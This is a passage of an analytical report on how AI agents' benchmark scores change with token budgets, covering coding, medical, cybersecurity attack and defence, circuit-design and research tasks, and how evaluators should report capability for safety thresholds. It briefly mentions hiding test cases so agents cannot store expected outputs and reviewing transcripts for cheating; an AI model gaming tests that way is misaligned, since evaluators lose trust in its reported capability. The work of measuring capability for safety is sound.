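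SWE-Bench Pro scores did flatten after that, rising only about 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens between 16 and 30 million, although the scaffold ended most of the failed runs for repeating an answer. The FrontierMath runs stopped at 10 million tokens, so it is unknown whether mathematics scores would flatten at the same point. The CTF runs went to 50 million. A fair comparison would use the same range of budgets for every domain, or at least report gains per tenfold increase over a range they all share.

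### Whether the agent can check its own work

AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent. This fits the CTF tasks, where an agent can confirm that it has found the flag, and TerminalBench and FrontierMath, where it can run programs to test an idea.

The other tests fit less well. On Humanity's Last Exam, the agent's only tool was for submitting answers, yet scores rose by 8.3 points without correctness feedback and by 15.5 points with it. A reliable check therefore seems to help, but a model can also gain by working through a question again on its own. On SWE-Bench Pro, scores barely rose even though the agent could run code.

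One reason may be that the agent can't run the hidden tests that decide its score on SWE-Bench Pro, so its own checks may pass wrong answers. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed that a checker that sometimes passes wrong answers limits what repeated attempts can achieve, whatever the compute budget. Suppose 10% of an agent's attempts are correct and pass the check, and another 2% are wrong but also pass. If the agent stops at the first attempt that passes, its answer will be correct 10 times out of 12, or 83% of the time, and a budget for more attempts won't raise that rate.

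McFadyen and colleagues' results can't isolate the effect of checking because only the agents in software and mathematics had a command line, so the domain and the tools changed together. A tester could separate the two by running FrontierMath without Python and Humanity's Last Exam with it, leaving everything else the same. If the FrontierMath curve then flattened and the Humanity's Last Exam curve became steeper, the ability to check would explain much of the difference.

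### Whether the task needs knowledge or search

An agent can search for a proof or a security flaw by trying one approach after another, but more thinking may not help with a question that depends on a fact the model never learned. *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague and colleagues, 2024), which McFadyen and colleagues cite, found that step-by-step reasoning helps mainly with mathematics and symbolic problems.

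Humanity's Last Exam is a useful test of this explanation because it was meant to require expert knowledge. Its scores kept rising well past the usual token budget, so scores on a test of expert knowledge don't always level off there. But the exam covers many disciplines, and the published averages combine questions that may need a long calculation with others that may need an obscure fact. Separate curves for the two kinds of question would show whether the gains came mainly from calculation.

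Guessing by elimination may account for part of the gain with feedback, but not for the 8.3 points gained without it.

### Why HealthBench stays flat

HealthBench shows the clearest plateau in the study, and the hardest to explain. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the test may depend on knowledge the models already have, that the automatic grader may be unable to reward better answers, that the scaffold may not suit the test, or that several of these may be true at once.

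Revising answers raised the success rate on HealthBench by about 14 points, so models can improve on their first answers despite the plateau. Agents achieved 90% of this gain within three submissions, and three replies to a patient can easily fit within 16,000 tokens. The average score may have risen by much less than 14 points, because the threshold for success is the median score and a modest improvement can move many answers past it.

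Missing feedback about the score is unlikely to explain the levelling off, because runs with feedback gained only 0.5 points beyond 16,000 tokens, compared with 0.1 for runs without it. However, the feedback gave only the score, not which items on the physicians' checklist the answer had missed, so the agent may have had little idea how to improve.

A lack of medical knowledge is more plausible, since the agent had no search tool or reference books. If the model lacks the fact that two drugs interact, ten million tokens of revision may never produce it. Ten fresh runs did far better than one long run on this test, which suggests that the model often has more knowledge than appears in one answer. But part of that advantage probably comes from grading errors, as the previous section explained.

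There are also reasons to suspect the grader. When two stronger models regraded the answers GPT-4o-mini had graded, average scores differed between graders by up to 15 points, almost fifty times the measured gain. The two stronger models didn't agree closely with each other either (their scores had a correlation of 0.78). To flatten the curve, though, the grader would have to miss the improvements that come with more work, such as a clearer explanation or a better order of advice, and not just be too strict or too generous by a constant amount. McFadyen and colleagues didn't test whether it missed them, but they found that newer models scored hardly any better than older ones on HealthBench, unlike on the other tests. This could be because the grader no longer detected progress, or because developers had improved their models mainly in other areas.

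The same model graded Humanity's Last Exam, where scores kept rising, so using a model as the grader doesn't always cause a plateau. Nearly all of the grader's mistakes on that exam came from 3 of the 20 questions checked. If the grader rejects a question's correct answer, the agent effectively can't get credit for that question, however long it works. Feedback makes this worse, because the agent is told its correct answer is wrong and looks for another.

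The table lists experiments that could separate the explanations for HealthBench. Each changes one thing and keeps the same conversations, models and token caps.

| Possible cause | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The grader misses improvements | Physicians compare early and late answers from the same run without knowing which is which | They prefer the late answers, but the grader scores both the same |
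| The model lacks knowledge | The agent gets a medical reference library | The curve keeps rising past 16,000 tokens |
| The agent can't tell what to improve | A critic without access to the checklist comments on each answer | The curve rises, although the agent has no new reference material |
| The scaffold ends runs too early | The agent has to continue after it repeats an answer | Later answers score higher |

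The physicians' comparison is the best place to start because it needs no new runs. If the physicians also see no improvement in the late answers, the grader isn't missing one, and the tester can go on to the other three experiments. The critic should not see the checklist because its comments would reveal the answer, and a rise in the score would be weak evidence of medical ability. If none of the four experiments raises the curve, a limit in the models becomes much more likely.

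### MirrorCode and budgets of billions of tokens

Performance on SWE-Bench Pro levels off at around 16 million tokens, but larger software projects can use far more. In MirrorCode, a test that Epoch AI developed with METR, an agent rebuilds a program without seeing its source code. The agent can run the original program, read its documentation and look at example tests, and its version must produce exactly the same output.

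The test has 25 target programs, including command-line utilities, interpreters and cryptography tools. Each has hundreds or thousands of test cases, and Epoch AI hides about a third of them so that an agent can't pass by storing the expected outputs in a table. A program counts as solved only if it passes every test. The agent can run the visible tests any number of times, so it gets much better feedback than on SWE-Bench Pro.

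In Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI estimates that this would take an engineer without AI 2 to 17 weeks. The model took 14 hours and cost $251. At the $85 per 100 million tokens that AISI reported for Opus 4.6, $251 would buy about 300 million tokens, but the actual number used could easily be quite different.

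The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, so they count as failures under the strict rule. A pass-or-fail curve for such a run would stay at zero for all 14 hours, even though the agent had built nearly the whole program. For work on this scale, a curve of the share of tests passed would be much more informative.

A test capped at 30 million tokens, where the SWE-Bench Pro runs stopped, would record a failure on any task that needs hundreds of millions. Performance on these tasks must therefore rise somewhere above that cap. Both sets of tasks involve software, so the plateau on SWE-Bench Pro can't be a general property of programming. Task size and feedback quality probably both contribute to the difference.

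MirrorCode doesn't show where scores stop improving. Its original study allowed 1 billion tokens per attempt, except on the largest programs, and the current leaderboard allows 10 billion. Comparing the two sets of scores wouldn't isolate the effect of the larger budget, because the leaderboard also leaves out the smallest programs, uses fewer programming languages and adds a seven-day time limit. Epoch AI warns against making the comparison.

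The time limit could create a plateau. One attempt at one of the largest programs ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. The leaderboard's rules would have stopped it after seven days, perhaps with most of its tokens unused. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 had the highest solve rate in June 2026, at 56%. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that every model failed on the most complex programs. Those failures might reflect a limit of the models or a budget that is still too small.

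Models may also have seen the original programs during training, since most are open source. Epoch AI screened for memorised code. Models rebuilt several programs with no sign of memorisation and failed on some with signs of it, so memorisation probably doesn't explain most of the results. It could still have reduced the number of tokens models needed to rebuild some programs.

### Attack and defence in cybersecurity

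Results can also differ within one domain. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) compares offensive and defensive security work. It uses Cybench, a public set of 39 CTF challenges, for attack and BOTS v1 for defence. In BOTS v1, the agent searches a fictional company's computer logs to work out how intruders got in and what they did. BOTS v1 has 31 scored questions, and each wrong answer reveals a hint that costs points.

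Each model ran three times on every task, usually with a limit of $2.10 per run. The agents didn't know their cost limit, so the score each model would have had with a limit of $0.80 was calculated from the same runs. The table also shows what share of the points missed at $0.80 was recovered with the larger budget.

| Model | Attack score | Missing points recovered | Defence score | Missing points recovered |
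|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% to 94.0% | 30% | 74.1% to 81.0% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% to 74.4% | 42% | 91.3% to 93.9% | 30% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% to 86.3% | 43% | 73.0% to 73.0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 43.9%, with a limit of $0.75 | Not tested | 73.8% to 77.8% | 15% |

Kassianik and colleagues conclude that attack benefits from extra compute and that defence depends more on using tools carefully. They point out that Opus 4.8 had the best defence score with 603 tool calls in total, while DeepSeek v4 Flash made 4,450 and scored about 21 points lower.

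The evidence that attack and defence respond differently to budget is weaker than this suggests. GPT-5.5 gained 6.9 points on defence and 2.6 on attack. Opus 4.8 gained far more on attack, but it already scored 91.3% on defence at the lower limit, so it could gain at most 8.7 points there. As a share of the points each model had left to gain, neither model's gains differed much between attack and defence. DeepSeek v4 Pro's results provide no evidence about attack, because its limit was below $0.80 from the start.

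Kassianik and colleagues also gave DeepSeek v4 Flash a limit of $4.20 on defence, and its score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9%. But its total spending fell from $43.50 to $39.29, so the agent didn't use the larger budget. A separate limit of 250 messages ended 14 of its 93 runs. The result shows that raising the cost limit made little difference in this setup, but it doesn't show how the model would have scored if it had done more work.

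BOTS v1 also awards fewer points for a correct answer after two hints than for one on the first try, so a larger budget can raise accuracy more than it raises the score. Agents could make only five web searches and a few lookups of suspicious files and domains per question. These limits keep costs realistic, but they stay the same when the token budget grows.

Models may also have memorised some answers, because the questions have been public since 2017. Given only the questions and no tools, GPT-5.5 earned 54.9% of the points, Opus 4.8 earned 50.0% and GPT-5.6 Luna earned 13.1%. As with ExploitBench, memorised answers could make a curve rise early and then flatten. Testing on new incidents that no model could have seen would better show how performance on defensive tasks changes with a larger token budget.

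Refusals complicate the comparison in the other direction, because an agent that refuses at the start gains nothing from a larger budget, so its curve would be flat however skilled the model is. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9.4% on the attack tasks because it refused 106 of its 117 runs. It scored 87.2% after OpenAI verified the researchers' account, although other conditions may also have changed between the two sets of runs. Counting refusals separately would avoid mistaking them for a lack of skill when comparing attack with defence, or cybersecurity with other domains.

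### Circuit design

*AnalogLayoutWorld* (Peiji Li, Jianqiu Chen and colleagues, November 2026) tests agents on hardware design. The agent receives the design of an analog circuit and must arrange the parts and wires on a chip. Each of the 40 tasks has a three-hour limit. The agent can check whether its layout obeys the manufacturing rules and matches the original circuit, and it can simulate the result.

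Repeated checking helped. Among the runs that eventually passed their own check of the manufacturing rules, 90% did not pass on the first attempt. For the check against the original circuit, the figure was 67%. This supports AISI's idea that agents make good use of extra work when they can test the result.

The study attributes part of the gap between models to how well they use extra compute. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol made more tool calls and worked longer on larger circuits, and their scores fell less with circuit size than those of most other models. But every run had the same three-hour limit, so this pattern shows that larger tasks use more compute, not that a larger budget would raise the score on any given circuit. Greenblatt drew the same distinction.

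A longer time limit would probably affect the models differently. GLM-5.3 Flash, a model with downloadable weights, ran out of time in 51 of its 120 attempts, so more time might have turned some of its failures into successes. GPT-6 Astra never reached the limit. It used an average of 11.2 million tokens per task and scored 0.75 out of 1, while GLM-5.3 used 34.5 million and scored 0.48.

Some of Astra's failures were not caused by the budget. In one task, all three of its layouts passed the electrical and manufacturing checks but were more than 22 times as long as they were wide, when the test allowed a ratio of at most 4. The circuits were too long because the agent laid out a resistor in a straight line. Each time, it tried a folded version, which failed a check, and went back to the straight one. It stopped with time left, so raising the limit alone would not have changed the result.

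### AI research and the natural sciences

There is more evidence about AI research tasks at different budgets, but most of it measures budgets in hours instead of tokens. In PostTrainBench and RE-Bench, agents often stopped early or did better with fresh starts. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much early stopping contributes to a plateau, using 665 runs of seven models on AutoLab, a set of 36 research engineering tasks with limits of 2 to 12 hours.

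On AutoLab, agents chose to stop in 66% of the runs, and the median stop came after only 32% of the time allowed. Zheng and colleagues attributed 28% of the late flattening in the curve to runs ending and the other 72% to slower progress in the runs that continued. Most of the slowdown would therefore remain even if every agent kept working and improved at the same rate as those runs.

The agents that stopped hadn't run out of possible improvements. Zheng and colleagues compared each stopped run with others by the same model on the same task that had a similar score at that moment but kept going. The runs that continued gained another 4.8 points on average by the deadline. On FrontierSWE, a set of software tasks with a 20-hour limit, the equivalent gain was 7.2 points. In both AI research and software, then, a curve can flatten partly because agents leave time unused.

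EdgeBench, with its 12-hour runs on science, software and other tasks, also found continued gains. But none of the studies discussed here reports a separate curve of performance against tokens for biology or chemistry. Humanity's Last Exam covers many disciplines, but McFadyen and colleagues give only its overall score. Cyber results are a poor substitute because an agent attacking a server learns within seconds whether an exploit worked, while a laboratory experiment can take days and give an unclear result. AISI expects weaker gains where feedback is delayed or noisy, but it hasn't tested this in the natural sciences.

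### When more work lowers the score

McFadyen and colleagues cite *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, a 2025 paper by Gema and colleagues, as evidence that longer runs can also hurt performance. Models have changed a great deal since then, so the result may not hold for current ones.

Results from 2026 are mixed. On the BOTS v1 defence questions, GPT-5.5 scored 81.0% at its standard reasoning effort and 81.4% at high effort, so more reasoning made no noticeable difference. On AutoLab and FrontierSWE, Zheng and colleagues found that keeping an agent's last attempt instead of its best one lowered scores by about 8 points. Recent agents can therefore still finish with a worse result than they had earlier. This doesn't necessarily mean their reasoning got worse, because an agent may try a risky change that fails.

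A performance curve based on each run's best answer can't show such harm. To find out whether a larger budget is safe to use in practice, testers should also plot the score of the latest answer at each budget.

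## Comparing model generations and reporting a score that is still rising

Some models gain much more than others from extra tokens, so the gap between two models can depend heavily on the budget. The table shows two hypothetical models that each attempt the same 100 tasks five times. Reach is the number of tasks a model solves in at least two runs, and reliability is the share of runs on those tasks that succeed.

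| Token budget | Older model: reach | Reliability | Score | Newer model: reach | Reliability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 40 | 75% | 30% | 40 | 80% | 32% |
| 10 million | 40 | 90% | 36% | 60 | 80% | 48% |
| 100 million | 40 | 95% | 38% | 80 | 80% | 64% |

If no task is solved only once, the score is reach times reliability. At 1 million tokens the models are two points apart, a gap that chance could easily produce with 500 runs each. A tester who stopped there would report no clear progress. At 100 million tokens the gap is 26 points. With the extra tokens, the older model solves the same 40 tasks more often, while the newer one solves 40 tasks it couldn't solve with the smallest budget.

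### Reach, reliability and efficiency

McFadyen and colleagues applied this split to the progress between real models on six tests. They added efficiency as another component, defined as the number of output tokens a model needs for a task it can solve. The table shows the change from the oldest model to the newest on tasks of average difficulty, calculated from their estimates.

| Test | Reach (share of tasks) | Reliability | Output tokens per solved task |
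|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 points | +61 points | No clear change |
| AISI's CTF suite | +49 points | +22 points | 75% fewer |
| TerminalBench 2.0 | +25 points | +15 points | 33% fewer |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | +22 points | No clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 points | No clear change | 49% fewer |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | +10 points | 19% fewer |

Newer models could solve more tasks on every test, and they were more reliable on all but HealthBench. Their efficiency improved less consistently. On the CTF suite, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, the increase in solvable tasks was largest among the harder ones, where a small token budget is most likely to stop a model before it finishes.

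The FrontierMath figures are large but come from only twelve problems, so 63 points is seven or eight problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, reach had little room to grow because all six models could already solve 71 of the 100 tasks. On the CTF suite, all ten models could solve only 27 of the 71 tasks.

A model can score higher at a large budget without gaining more from each extra token. On FrontierMath and TerminalBench, the rank correlation of release date with score at the cap was 0.87, while its correlation with the rate of improvement after a model's first successes was 0.60. With six models in random order, a correlation of at least 0.60 would occur about 7% of the time. On Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, newer models improved hardly any faster than older ones. The evidence that newer models make better use of extra tokens is strong for the CTF suite, moderate for FrontierMath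 and TerminalBench, and weak for the rest.

Reach also depends on the number of runs. A model with a 10% chance of solving a task in each run has an 8% chance of solving it at least twice in five runs, and a 26% chance in ten. A tester who makes ten runs per task will tend to report a larger reach than one who makes five, so comparisons need the same number of runs for each model. Reliability has a minimum, because with five runs any task within reach has a success rate of at least 40%.

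Average token use can make a more efficient model look less efficient. Suppose an older model solves ten tasks with 1 million tokens each. A newer model solves the same ten with half as many tokens, and ten harder tasks with 5 million each. Its average is 2.75 million tokens, even though it used fewer on every task that both models solved. McFadyen and colleagues checked for this by comparing only tasks that every model could solve. With this restriction, the estimated saving in output tokens fell from 75% to 60% on the CTF suite and rose from 33% to 39% on TerminalBench. Output tokens are a small part of the total in a long run, so these savings don't show how much further a given token budget would go.

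### Tasks on which newer models do worse

A rise in the average score can hide losses on individual tasks. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks. Some of these losses may be due to luck. If two models each solve a task half the time and get five runs each, the newer one will have fewer successes on about 38% of such tasks. AISI described the full analysis as forthcoming in July, so it is unclear how many of the losses would persist with more runs.

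If a newer model really is worse than an older one at some tasks, that matters for safety because an attacker can choose any available model. A developer that tests only its newest model might miss what an older one does better. It could instead report the best result on each task across all the models it still offers, after confirming with fresh runs that the result wasn't just luck.

### Cyber time horizons at 2.5 and 50 million tokens

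Token budgets also affect estimated time horizons. AISI estimated that one recent model's cyber horizon at an 80% success rate was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with 50 million. For the strongest models, the horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours.

The gap between the two horizons grew from less than an hour and a half to ten hours, but their ratio rose only from 3 to 3.5, because the larger budget multiplied the shorter horizon by six and the longer one by seven. Both horizons grew much less than the budget, which increased 20-fold.

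The 14-hour figure is the least certain of the four. As of May, the longest task in the suite took 12 hours, and success rates without the cap were too high for AISI to calculate a horizon. AISI's July estimates use a logistic curve with a penalty, which generally stops the curve from taking extreme values when there are few failures, so the 14-hour figure may depend a good deal on that statistical choice. A suite with many tasks of 10 to 40 hours would give a firmer estimate.

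The token budget also changes how fast the field appears to be moving. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend at the frontier was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. For example, if the horizon doubled every four months at the smaller budget, it would double every two and a half months at the larger one. Over a year, it would grow 8-fold at the smaller budget and 28-fold at the larger. At these rates, if the larger budget multiplies the frontier horizon by seven today, it would have only doubled it a year ago.

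Those doubling times are invented. AISI's published doubling time is 4.7 months with 2.5 million tokens, up to February 2026, and leaving out any one model moves it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Dividing 4.7 by 1.6 would not give a valid doubling time for the larger budget, because the two numbers cover different models. The 4.7 months covers models since late 2024 and leaves out Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which both beat that trend, while the 60% covers only the past year's models. To compare the two budgets, a tester has to fit both trends to the same models.

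### METR's longer tasks

METR updated its time horizons in November. The update adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude from METR's tests of public models that capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

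AISI fixes the budget and calculates a horizon for it. Before the November update, METR set a budget high enough that it shouldn't affect the result, then checked afterwards that it had been sufficient. That check is harder to pass as tasks get longer. At 5,000 tokens per minute of human work, the rate assumed earlier for the most efficient successful runs, a 40-hour task would take about 12 million tokens, and a typical run might need several times as many. METR's cap was 8 million when it first tested Opus 4.5. Comparisons between the new horizons and older ones should therefore take into account the cap used for each and the share of runs that reached it.

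The update also includes tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. A score of zero is a floor effect, so it doesn't show whether more tokens would help. Rating each design from poor to excellent at several token budgets would be more informative.

Equal increases in time horizon may not be equally difficult. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes as task length increases from about 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If AISI's cyber tasks have a similar range, a small improvement in a model, or a modestly larger budget, could greatly increase its time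 horizon within that range.

METR's doubling times seem more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the doubling times while allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. They changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The reanalysis concerned human times, so it doesn't conflict with AISI's finding that the trend depends on the token budget.

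### What to report if the curve never flattens

Noam Brown argued in June 2026 that models' scores often level off only at token budgets too large to afford, so testers often couldn't just report the score at the plateau. The newer model in the example above gains 16 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. If this continued, it would score 80% at 1 billion tokens and 96% at 10 billion, and it would not have to level off until then. At AISI's price of $85 per 100 million tokens, a 10-billion-token run would cost up to $8,500, and five runs on each of 100 tasks would cost up to $4.25 million.

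Some curves have risen over an even wider range. METR's review of capability metrics quotes results for AlphaCode, an early programming system, whose accuracy rose from near zero on the first try to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. Brown is therefore right that testers can't count on finding a plateau. On HealthBench, however, a tester could find the plateau for a few cents per run.

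A curve that never flattens has no plateau score, so METR's review describes several alternatives. One is to fix a score and compare how many tokens each model needs to reach it. In the example, the older model needs 10 million tokens to score 36%, while the newer one needs about 1.8 million if its score rises linearly with the logarithm of the token budget. This works well for tracking declines in the number of tokens needed, but it gives no answer for a score of 48%, which the older model can't reach because it can solve only 40 tasks, however many tokens it uses.

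Evaluators can also report how much the score rises with a larger token budget. From 10 million to 100 million tokens, the older model gains 2 points and the newer one gains 16. This measure is useful alongside a score but misleading on its own, since a weak model can improve faster than a strong one that is already near the maximum score.

METR also describes how to subtract the cost from the value of the result. Suppose each solved task is worth $200 to the user, and the newer model always spends its whole budget. The average net value per task is about $63 at 1 million tokens, $88 at 10 million and $43 at 100 million, so 10 million is the best of the three budgets. If a solved task is worth $1,000, the best is 100 million, with a net value of $555. The best budget therefore depends on what a solved task is worth to the user, which a tester usually doesn't know.

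Other metrics compare the agent with a person. The expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a human given the same money. METR says that agents tend to outperform humans on small budgets and do worse on large ones, so their performance curves usually cross. If the agent is ahead at every budget, the horizon has no finite value, and METR suggests using the ratio of human cost to agent cost for the same result instead.

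In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Toby Ord (2025) also argues that if progress comes mainly from using more compute per task, the first AI systems to match humans at a job may cost more than the people who do it. Such systems would have less immediate effect on the economy, and policymakers could see what the systems can do before they become widespread. Developers would also be able to run fewer copies. If each task took 100 times as much compute, the same chips could run only a hundredth as many.

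On cyber tasks, agents already seem to be much cheaper than people. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs. If each run cost $85, as it did with Opus 4.6, a complete attack would cost about $142 on average, including failed runs. Twenty hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour would cost $2,000. Mythos Preview may be more expensive than Opus 4.6, but each run would have to cost about 14 times as much to match the cost of the expert.

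Ord's argument about labour costs concerns large-scale use and, as Ord notes, doesn't apply to every kind of misuse. Someone who wants a model's help with one dangerous task, such as obtaining a biological weapon, needs only a few successful runs and may be willing to pay far more than the work would normally cost. For this kind of risk, the score at the largest budget matters most, even if few people could afford that budget.

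Brown, METR and Ord are therefore partly answering different questions. A tester who wants to know the most that a rich attacker or government could achieve needs the largest budget available, and even then the result may be a lower bound. Finding out what ordinary users can do requires the score at a price they would pay. Publishing the whole curve with costs marked answers both questions as far as the data allow. The curve also stays useful as prices fall, because readers can work out what each budget would cost at current prices.

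### What published evaluations leave out

Most published scores come with too little information to place them on such a curve. The table shows what was missing from the 61 sources that McFadyen and colleagues reviewed.

| Setting | Sources that don't report it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on turns | 57 | 93% |
| Limit on cost | 57 | 93% |
| Limit on time | 47 | 77% |
| Limit on tokens | 42 | 69% |
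| Runs per task | 34 | 56% |
| Answers allowed per run | 28 | 46% |

Some of these omissions are harmless. A tester who limits tokens may have no reason to also limit turns or cost, though saying so would help. Leaving out the number of runs is harder to justify, because every evaluation has one and readers need it to judge how much of a difference could be luck.

Sources also report token limits more often for some tests than for others. Nine of the 12 sources for FrontierMath scores gave a limit, but only one of the 20 for SWE-Bench Pro did. Two developers' SWE-Bench Pro scores could therefore come from very different token budgets without readers being able to tell.

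### A model report

Here is what a good report might contain for the newer model in the example. The cost assumes $85 per 100 million tokens.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Task set | 100 tasks, five runs each |
| Token cap | 100 million per run, counting input, output and reasoning tokens; the agent doesn't know the cap |
| Setup | Simple scaffold; compaction at 130,000 tokens; no limit on turns; the agent learns whether each answer is correct |
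| Scoring rule | A run succeeds if any answer is correct |
| Performance curve | 32% at 1 million tokens, 48% at 10 million, 59% at 50 million, 64% at 100 million |
| How runs ended | 320 succeeded (64%), 135 reached the cap (27%), 45 stopped early without succeeding (9%) |
| Slope over the last doubling | 16 points per tenfold increase (95% interval 8 to 25, from resampling tasks) |
| Reach and reliability at the cap | 80 tasks, solved in 80% of runs |
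| Hard tasks, chosen in advance | 40 tasks that take experts over four hours: 20% at 10 million tokens, 50% at 100 million |
| Tasks never solved | 20, of which 12 have a working reference solution |
| Late successes | Reviewers read all 24 transcripts from the last doubling and found no cheating |
| Cost | About 18 billion tokens, or $15,200, which is $48 per success |

The most useful rows for judging a larger budget are those that give the run outcomes and the slope. If the tester raised only the cap, the 135 censored runs could still succeed, but the 45 that stopped early would end as before, so the score would stay between 64% and 91% however many tokens the agent had. The slope indicates that the score was still rising at 100 million tokens. Hard tasks account for 60 of the 80 successes gained between 10 and 100 million tokens.

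Of the 20 tasks the model never solved, 12 are known to be solvable. The other eight might be impossible, so even a better model might not reach 100%. To compare this model with another, a tester would need to use the same tasks, cap and setup for both, and show both curves over the same range.

### What a rising curve means for a safety threshold

Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that scores above 60% on this test. The model has already passed that threshold, so further testing is unnecessary. Unless the developer's threshold specifies a smaller token budget, the safeguards should apply even though most people will never use 100 million tokens on a task.

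A threshold of 75% is harder to judge because the model scored below it while the curve was still rising, so the developer can't conclude that the model is incapable of passing. If the slope stayed at 16, the score would reach 75% at about 490 million tokens, or $410 per run. With the slopes at either end of the interval, the cost would be between about $230 and $2,000. These are rough extrapolations, and the curve could flatten before reaching 75%. But a serious attacker could easily afford these amounts, so it would be reasonable to apply the safeguards now or to delay both the decision and the release until a longer test is complete.

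To extend the test without repeating every run, the tester could continue a random 40 of the 135 censored runs from 100 to 500 million tokens, for at most $13,600. If none of the 40 succeeded, then, treating the runs as independent, probably no more than about 7% of the 135 would succeed by 500 million tokens, and the score at that budget would probably stay below 66%. If 20 succeeded, the estimated score would be about 78%, and the model would probably have passed.

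Raising the cap alone couldn't take the model past a threshold of 95%, because 9% of its runs ended early. The model might still pass 95% if an attacker restarted those runs or used a scaffold that kept them going, so the tester should try both before treating 91% as an upper limit.

If the main concern is widespread misuse by people with little money, the scores at 1 and 10 million tokens are more relevant than the score at the cap. Scores that are valid at today's prices can be too low a year later because, as AISI notes, falling token prices make large budgets accessible to more people. If prices fell tenfold, someone who can now afford 10 million tokens per task could afford 100 million, and the score relevant to that person would rise from 48% to 64% with the same model.
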